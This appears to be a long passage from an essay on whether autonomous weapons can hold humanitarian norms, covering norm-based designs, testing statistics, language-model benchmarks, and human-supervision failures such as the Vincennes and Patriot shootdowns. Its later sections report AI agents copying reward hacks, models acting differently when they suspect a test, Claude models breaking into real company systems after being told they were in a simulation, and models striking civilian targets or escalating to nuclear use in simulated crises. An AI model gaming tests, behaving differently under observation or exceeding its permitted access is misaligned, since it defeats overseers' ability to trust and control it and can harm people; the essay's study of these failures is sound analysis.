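Even a much smaller error would have changed the answer, because the score reaches zero at 0.6 expected deaths. A commander who knows that the sensors usually miss half the danger can compensate by doubling the weight, as the third row shows. However, the weapon will then refuse some attacks that would have been acceptable, and no increase in the weight can protect people the sensors have missed completely.

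Misidentifying the target is worse still, because it makes both sides of the calculation wrong. If the "troop carrier" is a minibus with four civilians inside, its military value is zero and its passengers must be added to the expected civilian deaths. With the original weight of 10 and the 0.5 deaths expected among bystanders, the true score is 0 − 10 × (4 + 0.5) = −45.

The most serious objection to any weapon that relies on norms is that they can govern only what the weapon perceives. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics demand more perception than the law does. A soldier must clearly express that he is surrendering, for example by laying down his weapon and raising his hands, so a machine does not have to detect an intention he has not shown. The law also judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot does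 not have to recognise a wounded man whom only an infantryman in the same trench could see. Wood therefore argues that the principle of distinction limits where and how forces may use a weapon, and seldom makes the weapon itself unlawful. If an anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, its users must consider that risk before sending it to a place with building sites.

That is a good reply to the claim that the law already bans all such weapons. It gives much less support to the idea that a weapon's norms could replace human oversight, because Wood leaves the crucial judgement to the people who choose when and where to use the weapon. The bulldozer driver is safe because a commander knew about the building site, not because of any restraint built into the weapon.

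### Who decides what a life weighs?

Proportionality is also a problem, because the law doesn't specify how much weight to give civilian lives relative to military advantage, and two reasonable commanders may disagree about what counts as excessive. The attack in the example would go ahead if civilian lives had a weight of 10, but not if they had a weight of 13.

Armed forces have used numbers for this before. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes its thresholds for acceptable civilian harm from an American military concept, the non-combatant casualty value. This value has mainly been a limit above which an attack needs more senior approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for instance, attacks expected to kill about 30 civilians or more reportedly had to go to the defence secretary. Omand's number would determine whether the expected harm is acceptable, rather than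 when an officer must ask for a second judgement.

*The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues more generally that AI makes the open-ended parts of the law of war more mechanical. That could make attacks more consistent, since soldiers in the same army may currently apply quite different standards. But a weight set too low, like any other software fault, would affect every attack.

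The inputs also have to be simple enough for someone to supply. *Toward Modeling and Automating Ethical Decision Making* describes a program for military use that compares how evil two courses of action would be, and reports a trade-off between simplifying the inputs and getting reliable outputs. The score above leaves out injuries, damage to a water supply and the chance that waiting an hour would empty the street. Each item a designer adds makes the score more realistic but requires another weight and another estimate that could be wrong.

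### Training a weapon on principles and examples

Coded rules and weights cover only what their designers thought of. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, Ukraine, a Russian soldier surrendered to a Ukrainian drone by gesturing at its camera. The operators dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he did. A programmer who had listed white flags and raised hands as the signs of surrender could easily have missed his gestures. Howard therefore wants to add a learned approach to Arkin's rules, in which weapons would acquire habits of moral response through practice, much as children do.

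Developers of large language models already train general norms into them in a broadly similar way. They start with a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and often on images too. They then write principles in ordinary language, which for a weapon might include "do not attack anyone who has clearly stopped fighting". The model drafts a response to a situation, criticises the draft using the principles and rewrites it, and the developers train it on the improved version. The model then compares pairs of responses, and training rewards those that fit the principles better. Finally, the developers test it on situations that were not in its training.

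Anthropic developed this method for Claude. Reason reports that the company published the model's written "constitution" in May 2023. Other companies have relied more on people's ratings of a model's answers, though developers often combine the two. For a weapon, the training situations would be simulated attacks with realistic sensor images, and the possible responses would include firing, holding fire, moving for a better view and asking a person.

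A model trained like this might treat the soldier at Bakhmut correctly even if no one had shown it that gesture, because it has learned from many descriptions of people begging for their lives. This is an advantage over a fixed list. The training also resembles how an army teaches recruits, starting with principles and moving on to examples, correction and harder exercises.

Training a model is less like training a recruit when it comes to what the training rewards. An instructor can tell a recruit why he must not shoot a man who has given up, and the recruit already has some idea of what it is to be helpless. Training a model rewards its responses, so it may learn any cue that reliably predicts the right one. If everyone who surrenders in the training images has empty hands, the weapon may learn to look for empty hands, and could then shoot a man waving a white shirt because he is holding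 something. A general model is less likely to make this mistake than older image-recognition software, because it has also learned from text what surrender means. But its developers still have to connect that knowledge to a blurred shape on a thermal camera.

Training a machine also has advantages over training a soldier. Developers can put a weapon through a million simulated surrenders, which no army could do with a recruit. Once training stops, the weapon's norms stay fixed until someone updates them, so they would not erode over a long deployment as soldiers' norms can. However, the weapon also would not learn from a serious mistake until it was updated.

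Learned norms also face practical obstacles. A weapon that has lost its radio link has to run the model on board, so the model must work quickly on a compact computer. Some leading developers have also ruled out this use. OpenAI says that its agreement with the Pentagon covers only models with safety training that run in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where autonomous lethal weapons could use them. Anthropic's limits on Claude, the subject of its dispute with the Pentagon, rule out the same use. A military that wanted a weapon with learned norms might therefore have to train its own model or find a more willing supplier.

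### Interpreting and inspecting learned norms

A principle in ordinary language still needs interpretation, for example to decide when someone has "clearly" stopped fighting. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines how models may interpret the same rule inconsistently, and tests ways of rewording rules to make interpretations more consistent while staying close to the original meaning. Rewording can help with careless drafting, but some of the vagueness lets the principle cover new cases. The more precisely developers define surrender, the closer they come to a coded list that leaves out the soldier at Bakhmut.

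Arkin objects to learned norms because how they work is opaque. According to Howard, Arkin's minimum requirements are that a robot can justify its decisions and that its operator can predict what it will do, and he believes neural networks meet neither. Howard replies that people are also unpredictable and often make up their explanations afterwards, so he questions why anyone should demand more of a robot.

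Armies trust people whose minds they cannot inspect, as Howard rightly says, but they also supervise those people. If a weapon is as hard to inspect as a soldier, that is a reason to supervise it at least as closely. Howard wants governments to test such weapons in realistic conditions and certify the results, with standards that depend on the weapon's job. An anti-tank missile may only have to distinguish tanks from cars, while an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions.

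### Weapons that can only refuse

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose a much more modest system, in which a person still chooses the target. The weapon's AI only looks for protected symbols, protected places and signs of surrender, and calls off the attack if it finds one that the planners did not expect. Galliott and Scholz call this "minimally-just" AI, and contrast it with Arkin's governor, which has to work out the full range of what is permissible. Their examples of attacks it might prevent include a missile hitting a Red Cross building and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses it.

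The software's great advantage is that it can never start an attack. If it recognises nine red crosses out of ten, nine strikes stop and the tenth goes ahead as it would have without the software. Mistakes of perception are therefore less dangerous than in a weapon that chooses its own targets. The main risk is that planners become careless because they expect the weapon to catch their errors. The machine that could have objected to Ramos's order in Khost, but not fired, would have worked on the same principle. The Belfer Center describes similar warning systems that look for passing civilians and humanitarian symbols and can pause an attack.

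An enemy could abuse the system by painting red crosses on its ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that the Red Cross could help to identify false sites, and that planners who already know about a deception can tell the weapon to expect the symbol. But this takes time before the launch, and it lets planners switch off the protection, so the weapon will attack a real hospital if they wrongly believe it is a fake.

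An enemy could also try to make a real symbol unrecognisable. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear, and image-recognition software misclassified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team found that software which first located the sign in the whole scene, as a weapon would have to, still recognised the altered signs. Galliott and Scholz find this encouraging but accept that more research is needed.

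The design's biggest limitation is its narrowness. Most civilians do not wear a protected symbol, so a farmer with a shovel or a family in a car has no symbol for the software to detect, despite having the same legal protection as a hospital. The people who choose the targets remain responsible for protecting these civilians. A refusal-only weapon is therefore a useful backup for human oversight, and its designers do not offer it as a replacement.

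A missile-defence gun that holds fire whenever it detects a friendly aircraft's signal might prevent an accident like the one over the Red Sea, but a false signal could let a missile through.

### Which of these is an internalised norm?

The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab, which Arkin directed, describes its work as creating an artificial conscience by limiting what a robot does. But in the simulations, the software that chooses the robot's actions would attack every enemy it identified, including mourners. All the restraint comes from a separate component, the governor, which inspects each proposed action. Arkin's wider design would also build constraints into the software that proposes the actions, but the governor on its own is an approval step that runs at machine speed. The adaptor is a similar check, which disables weapons when a number calculated with a formula from the psychology of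 guilt gets too high.

Omand's weights are closer to rules of engagement, because a commander sets them and can change them before the next mission. The refusal-only design is a last-minute check. Of these designs, only the learned disposition makes restraint part of how the weapon chooses what to do.

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* proposes a hybrid design that uses learned methods to cope with a complex battlefield and explicit legal reasoning to keep decisions transparent. For example, a learned model might select whether to hold fire or attack, and a governor might then block any attack that breaks a coded rule. If both parts rely on the same camera, however, they can make the same mistake, so the governor would need some information of its own, such as a map of hospitals or a signal from friendly aircraft.

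A hybrid would also let engineers test how far the weapon has internalised its norms. They could run it through thousands of simulated attacks and count how often the governor intervenes. If the governor blocks one proposal in five, the weapon still relies heavily on procedure to comply. If the governor almost never blocks one, and the model still holds fire when it should with the governor switched off, the model has probably internalised the norm, at least for situations like those simulated.

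## Do AI systems keep to their norms when tested?

Suppose a weapon with learned norms, and no governor to correct it, holds fire whenever it should in thousands of simulated attacks. Whether its makers can conclude that it will do the same in combat depends on how many attacks they simulated, how much the attacks varied, and whether the enemy will fight as they assumed.

### How many trials are enough

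Say a military wants to be 95% confident that a weapon makes wrongful attacks in fewer than 1 in 10,000 engagements. A weapon with a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 0.9999 chance of getting through one engagement without a wrongful attack, and a 0.9999ⁿ chance of getting through n of them. The testers need enough trials to make such a lucky run less than 5% likely:

0.9999ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

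That is about 30,000 trials without one wrongful attack. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

| Rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A simulator can easily run 30,000 engagements, but each one counts as a separate trial only if it is independent of the others. If engineers write 100 scenarios and run each one 300 times with slightly different weather, a weapon that gets a scenario right once will probably get it right every time. In the worst case, the 30,000 runs amount to only 100 independent trials, and 100 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

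The trials must also match the conditions in which forces will use the weapon, and an enemy can change those conditions. A weapon that hunts tanks might make no mistakes except when the tanks are parked among farm machinery, where it attacks a tractor one time in five. If only 1 test in 10,000 includes farm machinery, the weapon's overall error rate in testing is 1 in 50,000, and it has a better than even chance of passing all 30,000 trials. If the enemy then notices the flaw and hides its tanks among tractors half the time, the weapon would make a wrongful attack in one engagement in ten, although the weapon itself has not changed.

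Makers of self-driving cars also worry about rare conditions, but an enemy can study a weapon and deliberately create the conditions in which it fails. Testers can look for these weaknesses first by paying people to try to fool the weapon. This produces a list of faults to fix, but testers can't use it to calculate how confident to be in the weapon, because nobody knows how many tricks they missed.

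### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical performance

In January 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, invited bids for a programme on the ethics of autonomous weapons. *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) sets out two 12-month phases, in which teams develop benchmarks rather than weapons. The benchmarks score how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. The ratings follow the Pentagon's principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

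That December, DARPA (2024) named the seven teams: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX Technology Research Center, SAAB, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The programme's numerical targets apply to the benchmarks, not to any weapon. By the end of the programme, a benchmark should assess 95% of the scenarios it covers and return the correct rating 95% of the time when testers vary the details. Those targets are ambitious for a new measuring instrument, but an error rate of one in 20 is far too high to support a claim about 1 attack in 10,000. DARPA also wanted to judge a weapon's ethical reasoning separately from its ability to recognise objects. This helps engineers locate a fault, but protecting civilians requires both to work at once.

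DARPA's *ASIMOV* web page describes the programme's aims but gives no results. The closest thing to a published result is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), from a DARPA-funded project. Several of the researchers work at Kitware. *REBAR* uses the same five principles as ASIMOV and a similar scale of readiness levels, but does not mention the programme by name.

Diller and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter that searches for military equipment such as a mobile radar. Across 215 configurations, they varied its direction of approach, how well the target was hidden, and how many civilians were nearby and how close they were. The drone recognised civilians, enemies and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it did not reliably refrain from marking targets near bystanders, even in easy configurations, and they conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders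 are likely.

This drone would have passed a test of recognition alone. It had to meet several conditions before engaging a target, such as seeing the target from more than one viewpoint and labelling it consistently, but none of the listed conditions mentions bystanders. The drone may therefore have lacked the norm altogether, which is a different fault from breaking it.

The scoring method can also mislead, because a system's score can rise when it passes fewer tasks. The score is the difficulty of the easiest task the system passed, and a separate confidence figure gives the share of tasks it passed. In a worked example, a system passes tasks of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 and scores 30 with full confidence. On its next run it fails the easiest task, so its score rises to 50 while its confidence drops to 66%.

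### Knowing the law and applying it

Most public tests of trained norms use language models that answer in text and do not control weapons. The simplest tests check whether a model knows the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Scores ranged from 81% to 95%. One sample question asks what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. Another asks how an ethics official should answer a query about a general's financial disclosure, so a high score partly reflects knowledge that an autonomous weapon would not need.

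Models are also good at refusing openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with violations such as targeting civilians or using banned weapons. Most refused more than 90% of them, and the best, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, refused more than 98%. But these prompts made the crime obvious. A weapon is more likely to receive a location, a time and an image of trucks in a yard, and would have to recognise that the yard belongs to a clinic.

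In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real wars since 1945. They removed the names, added legal difficulties such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building, and had each model propose a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5%, and the small Llama-3.2-3B at 31%. The models that overlooked more constraints also broke more of them, so Li and colleagues attribute most violations to a failure to notice that the law applied.

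How often a model refused was a poor guide to how well it complied with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18% of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude, yet complied less often when it did answer. One weakness of the study is that three of the nine models tested also marked the answers. They used checklists written by experts in military law, which limited the room for favouritism.

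The small models matter most for a weapon that must run its software on board. Li and colleagues ran three of them on a laptop with a powerful graphics chip, first at 16-bit precision and then compressed to 4 bits, which saves memory by storing the parameters less precisely.

| Model | Compliance at 16 bits | Compliance at 4 bits | Average time per decision at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% | 20.3 s |
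| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% | 18.4 s |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% | 17.1 s |

Compression cut compliance by more than half, and the compressed models still finished within five seconds in fewer than 15% of scenarios. Newer small models probably do better, and engineers could train one specifically for this task. Larger models broke the law less often when they reasoned step by step before answering, but this is less useful for a weapon that must decide in five seconds than for a planner who has an hour.

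### How models behave in a simulated crisis

Longer simulations can reveal behaviour that single questions don't. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* reports 90 simulated conflicts, in each of which a single model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini-2.5 ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in 17% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 67%.

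The models also tolerated more harm as the conflicts went on. A strike on a civilian or dual-use target was expected to kill an average of 16.5 civilians in the first four turns and 27.7 in the last five. The models' parameters did not change during a run, so a model's conduct can change without further training. This weakens an apparent advantage of machines over soldiers, whose conduct can worsen over a long deployment. Designers could clear a weapon's memory after each engagement, but that would also erase any warning that a nearby building was full of refugees.

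Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing. Payne accepts that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, whose other features may have contributed. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time to think about each one, so the games test what a model does when it is about to lose rather than when it must act in seconds.

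A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found more restraint. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to questions about nuclear policy. In scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23% of answers. The models answered each question separately, as advisers, with no opponent provoking them and no earlier defeats. Although the two studies used different models and scenarios, restraint on single questions is weak evidence about how a model will behave in a long contest.

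Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the options. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Some of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's answers more random, which a weapon's designers could turn down. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

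### Whether norms survive in a group

Militaries plan to use many autonomous weapons together, so a norm that holds in one machine must also hold in a swarm. The closest recent evidence comes from AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave about 20,000 agents programming problems, each with a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and the instructions forbade the trick that would pass it.

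When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see in a shared record that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% cheated. Fewer did so when an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who saw one still copied it. In networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three rounds, the rate of cheating on the first problem was 12% with warnings from honest agents and 30% without them.

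Suppose the drones in a swarm ran on such agents and read a shared log of attacks. If one drone attacked a doubtful target and the log recorded a success, others might copy it. A drone that passed every test alone could therefore fail in a swarm. A trial with 50 drones that copy one another also would not count as 50 independent trials.

However, the experiments do not establish that drones would copy an unlawful killing. The offence was a coding trick, cheating was the only way to pass the test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results also do not apply to drones that never see one another's decisions. Even agents that see others cheat do not always copy them. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

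A group can also fail because each member leaves safety to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance a target for catching cases against a limit on costs, and could not meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team of nine agents wrote the software than when a single agent did. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model's teams scored only 3 points lower on safety.

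In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software or to fix a danger when they found one. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification and give one agent responsibility for the whole system, with the power to change anyone's work.

A swarm that divided up an attack could have this problem. One drone might find a vehicle, a second identify it and a third strike it, each doing its part correctly while none checked whether the street had filled with people. If every drone did the whole job itself, there would be less responsibility to pass on. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, on office tasks, so the size of the effect in a swarm is unknown. Their remedy relied on procedures, namely a written specification and an appointed safety lead, and as with soldiers,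 the agents' norms worked better when someone had the job of upholding them.

### When a model suspects a test

The most capable AI models increasingly recognise tests. In November 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of the internal activity of its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that such awareness makes it harder to tell from tests how a model will behave in the real world, according to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails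 as models grow more capable*.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete with an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice tested only one environment and calls the work tentative.

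An AI system can also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real companies' systems. A weapon that made the same mistake could kill people because it treated them as simulated.

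This adds a condition to the sample-size calculation. Thirty thousand clean trials are good evidence about combat only if the weapon cannot distinguish a trial from combat, or behaves the same way in both. The image-matching software in a cheap drone cannot recognise a test, so it does not pose this problem. Large general models do, and they also handled the law best in the experiments by Li and colleagues. Testers could reduce the problem by sending a weapon on real patrols with its warhead secretly disabled and recording what it tries to attack. Such trials would also take place in real conditions, though 30,000 of them would take a long time.

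### Disguise and unfamiliar surroundings

Good norms are no help if a weapon misreads the scene. In 2021 the American general Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition system that had worked well on images of a missile from one angle. When the Air Force gave it images of several missiles from a steeper angle, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence stayed at 90%. A rule to hold fire when in doubt would therefore not have helped.

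Vision software has improved a lot since then, but enemies can adapt to each improvement. Russia has laid car tyres across the wings of parked bombers, and Schuyler Moore, an American military technology chief, said in 2024 that this makes it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes an earlier DARPA trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect walking Marines. Eight Marines then tried to reach the robot undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, one dressed as a fir tree, and all eight succeeded.

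These tricks hide soldiers, which at first endangers only the weapon's owner. If the owner responds by letting the weapon fire on less evidence, the weapon will find more of the hidden soldiers but also shoot more civilians. Fighters who dress as civilians create the same pressure to accept less evidence.

Missing information also degrades a model's judgement. When Li and colleagues deleted between 20% and 80% of the sentences in their scenarios, the models' performance dropped sharply. But simulators have trouble reproducing physical deception. Diller and colleagues say their simulation cannot measure resistance to physical manipulation by an enemy. DARPA planned to include deception in the harder ASIMOV scenarios, but acknowledged that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up.

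### What the public knows about weapons in use

Armed forces test weapons before fielding them, as official rules often require, but they rarely publish error rates. Public evidence on fielded autonomous weapons comes mostly from accidents, captured wreckage, and statements by manufacturers and governments. Investigators cannot tell from the wreckage of Russia's V2U drones how often the drones attacked the wrong vehicle. The Trophy tank-protection system's reportedly clean record in Gaza is hard to interpret without knowing how often it fired with civilians nearby.

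Accidents pose the reverse difficulty, because they reveal some errors but not the number of engagements. Ten wrongful attacks would be a terrible record in 100 engagements and a very good one in a million. Some errors never come to light, particularly behind enemy lines, where the people hit may never be identified. None of this evidence can support an error rate like 1 in 10,000.

Complete records would still leave a gap in the evidence, because most weapons now in service do not rely on learned norms. The Phalanx gun has been in service for decades, but it filters for fast objects approaching a ship, so its record provides almost no evidence about whether a drone trained to recognise surrender would hold its fire.

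## Can a human supervisor catch a fast weapon's mistakes?

Even if tests cannot establish how often a weapon will break its norms, armed forces may hope that a supervisor will catch its mistakes. A supervisor can do so only if something reveals the mistake in time to act on it. Official inquiries into three shootdowns reconstruct what the crews could have seen and how long they had. The crew of the USS Vincennes misread largely correct computer data in 1988, while the crews in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 went along with a computer that was wrong.

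### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed those minutes from the ship's computer tapes and the crew's testimony.

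| Time (GMT) | What the ship's computer recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft 87 km away, sending a civilian identification code | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Same civilian code, climbing past 6,000 feet | Reported an F-14 fighter after one brief military signal |
| 06:51 | Climbing past 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that an F-14 was approaching; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
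| 06:52 | 37 km away, climbing to about 10,000 feet | Captain held fire at the range where he had planned to shoot |
| 06:53 | Climbing past 11,000 feet | Reported that it was descending and speeding up |
| 06:54 | 19 km away, at almost 13,000 feet and still climbing | Fired two missiles |

The radar and main computer tracked the airliner's height, speed and course correctly throughout. The false military signal came through a separate device that queries aircraft for their identification codes. An operator had to aim it at a particular area, and it did not follow a moving aircraft automatically. The operator selected the airliner as it took off and left the device aimed near the airport for almost 90 seconds. Investigators thought that a military aircraft on the ground had probably answered, and that unusual atmospheric conditions had carried its signal to the ship.

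The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent much of that time on the gunboats and a jammed gun, and relied on his air-defence officer for information about the aircraft. That officer relied on a petty officer, who was shouting that the aircraft was diving. Both men had consoles that would have shown that it was climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display altitude.

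The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about what would have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. General George Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report made much difference. He argued that even without the mistakes, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield that flew straight at him and ignored his warnings. Crowe was defending his own service, and in 1992 he conceded that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, although its crew had said otherwise in their radio warnings.

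In the same few minutes, the crew of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, read the civilian code, and their captain correctly judged the aircraft harmless because of its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His view seems never to have reached Rogers, who had a harder job because he was fighting gunboats and the aircraft was heading for his ship. But the example of the Sides suggests that a crew could have assessed the threat correctly in the time available.

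Rogers got a second opinion from the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who agreed that Rogers could fire after warning the aircraft. But Less had no live data link and knew little except what the Vincennes crew told him, so his approval didn't add another source of information.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery classed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), and they fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

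Patriot wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile for reasons that the battery's crew had little chance of spotting. Its programmers had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had, so the criteria were broad enough to include a descending jet. The Tornado's transponder had failed, probably because it lost power, and the jet's crew had no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the aircraft around them.

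The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been risky if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had fired within the rules and in what they believed was self-defence. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in a 2026 policy paper that the operator had less than ten seconds. The British figure is more credible, because the inquiry had the witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder.

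Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could select a target but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley is a psychologist who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and led a review of the shootdowns for the Army's research laboratory.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. Hawley believes that the interceptor's seeker, with no ballistic missile to hit, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, died.

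The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. A separate command to fire would have given the crew the second look that commanders wanted. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not ended the engagement after the launch, but Hawley regards that criticism as hindsight. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the findings took more than 20 months to come out, and that White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible.

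This record looks worse when the mistakes are measured against Patriot's shots than against friendly flights. American Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, calculates that the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of them. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, points out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 20,000 for each shootdown. Because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, even rare mistakes made up a large share of Patriot's shots. Patriot also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

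Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in 1992, but the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War. An Army board later called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automatic.

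After White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the invasion, so they hit no more friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission, and the restriction did no harm largely because no more came.

The Vincennes crew trusted their computer too little and the Patriot crews trusted theirs too much, so telling every crew to be more sceptical would not have solved both problems. The Vincennes crew needed to glance at the altitude reading, and the crew in Kuwait needed to watch the track for a few more seconds to see whether it still behaved like a missile. People are more likely to miss such checks when they are under strain. TWZ reports that before the Gettysburg fired on American jets in 2024, the Houthis had attacked earlier than its crew expected.

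### Reviewing targets that software suggests

Commanders largely decide how long the review of a planned attack takes. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. At one point it had reportedly marked about 37,000.

According to *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026), one of the officers said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Lavender was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time, and some of the people it marked had little or no connection to a militant group.

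The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so the review time and error rate remain allegations.

If the allegations are true, the check could catch very few errors. It would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. Amoroso and colleagues argue that reviewing targets this way breaches the legal duty to take precautions. They are right if the 20 seconds were the only human check, which the army disputes.

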